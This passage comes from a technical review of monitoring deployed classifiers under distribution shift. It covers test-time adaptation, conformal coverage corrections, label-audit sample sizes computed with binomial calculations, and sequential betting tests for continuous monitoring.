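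On severely corrupted ImageNet images, this raised one network's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 62.2% for TENT, a standard method that minimises entropy. It raised a second network's accuracy from 31.4% to 38.9%, while TENT reduced it to 25.5%.

As a monitor, the martingale detected even a slight change in brightness, but adaptation gradually limited the martingale's growth. The same effect appeared in the forecasting study, but here no true labels correct the model. When the martingale stops growing, the entropies match the source again, but the predictions may still be wrong. Like the entropy matching used for language models, the method assumes that the model should be as uncertain as it was at the start. Bar and colleagues also warn that a change in class proportions could trigger unnecessary adaptation.

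The false-alarm limit holds only if u averages 0.5 given everything that came before. It is not enough for each value to be uniformly distributed on its own, because dependent values can still produce long winning runs. Random updates to the model may also move the entropies away from their source distribution.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, keep a labelled source calibration set and adjust its threshold as the inputs and the model change. To calculate the adjustment, they measure shift by comparing the outputs of the original and current models on calibration and new inputs, then multiply that measure by a chosen constant. The size of each prediction set then determines how much its input contributes to further training.

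In one comparison with a 90% target, coverage was 37% without a correction, 56% with an earlier correction and 86% with the proposed correction. The average prediction set grew from 0.5 labels to 9.3. The printed formula subtracts the correction from the threshold, which would make the sets smaller, so the sign is probably an error. The constant is a more serious limitation, because a poor choice corrected too little or too much in the paper's tests. A team cannot tell whether its choice suits the new inputs without their true labels.

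### How many true labels an audit requires

A random sample of true labels avoids these assumptions. The team draws inputs at random from everything the model receives, obtains their true labels, and counts how many prediction sets do not contain the true label.

Suppose coverage should be 90% and the team wants to detect a fall to 80%. With 78 labels and an alarm at 13 or more misses, the binomial distribution gives a false-alarm probability of 4.5% and an 81% chance of detecting the fall. With 109 labels and an alarm at 17 or more misses, these probabilities are 4.3% and 90%.

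Detecting a smaller fall takes many more labels. With the same 5% limit on false alarms and 90% chance of detection, a fall to 85% takes about 360 labels to detect, and a fall to 88% takes about 2,070. Detecting a fall within one class requires labels from that class. If a disease affects 2% of patients, getting 109 labelled cases takes about 5,450 random draws from the patient population.

These calculations assume that coverage starts at 90%. With a small calibration set, it may start at 87% instead, and the audit with 109 labels would then raise an alarm about a quarter of the time even though nothing has changed. The team can measure the starting coverage with an audit at launch.

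If each audit has a 4.3% chance of a false alarm, 52 weekly audits have a 90% chance of producing at least one. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) develops sequential tests that limit this probability under continuous monitoring, even when true labels arrive late.

A simple version uses the same betting argument as the martingale. The wealth starts at 1, doubles each time a prediction set misses the true label, and is multiplied by 8/9 after each hit. If the probability of a miss is at most 10% each time, whatever happened before, the wealth does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If coverage is 80% from the start, the wealth reaches 20 after about 75 labels on average.

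The wealth shrinks while coverage is good, which delays the alarm if coverage falls later. After 100 labels at 90% coverage, the wealth is typically about 0.03, and recovering the loss takes roughly another 80 labels. Restarting the bet at regular intervals shortens the delay, but each restart allows another 5% chance of a false alarm.

The team must choose which inputs to label at random, since checking only those the model is unsure about would miss its confident errors. The team must also record each prediction set before the model trains on that input, with or without its true label.
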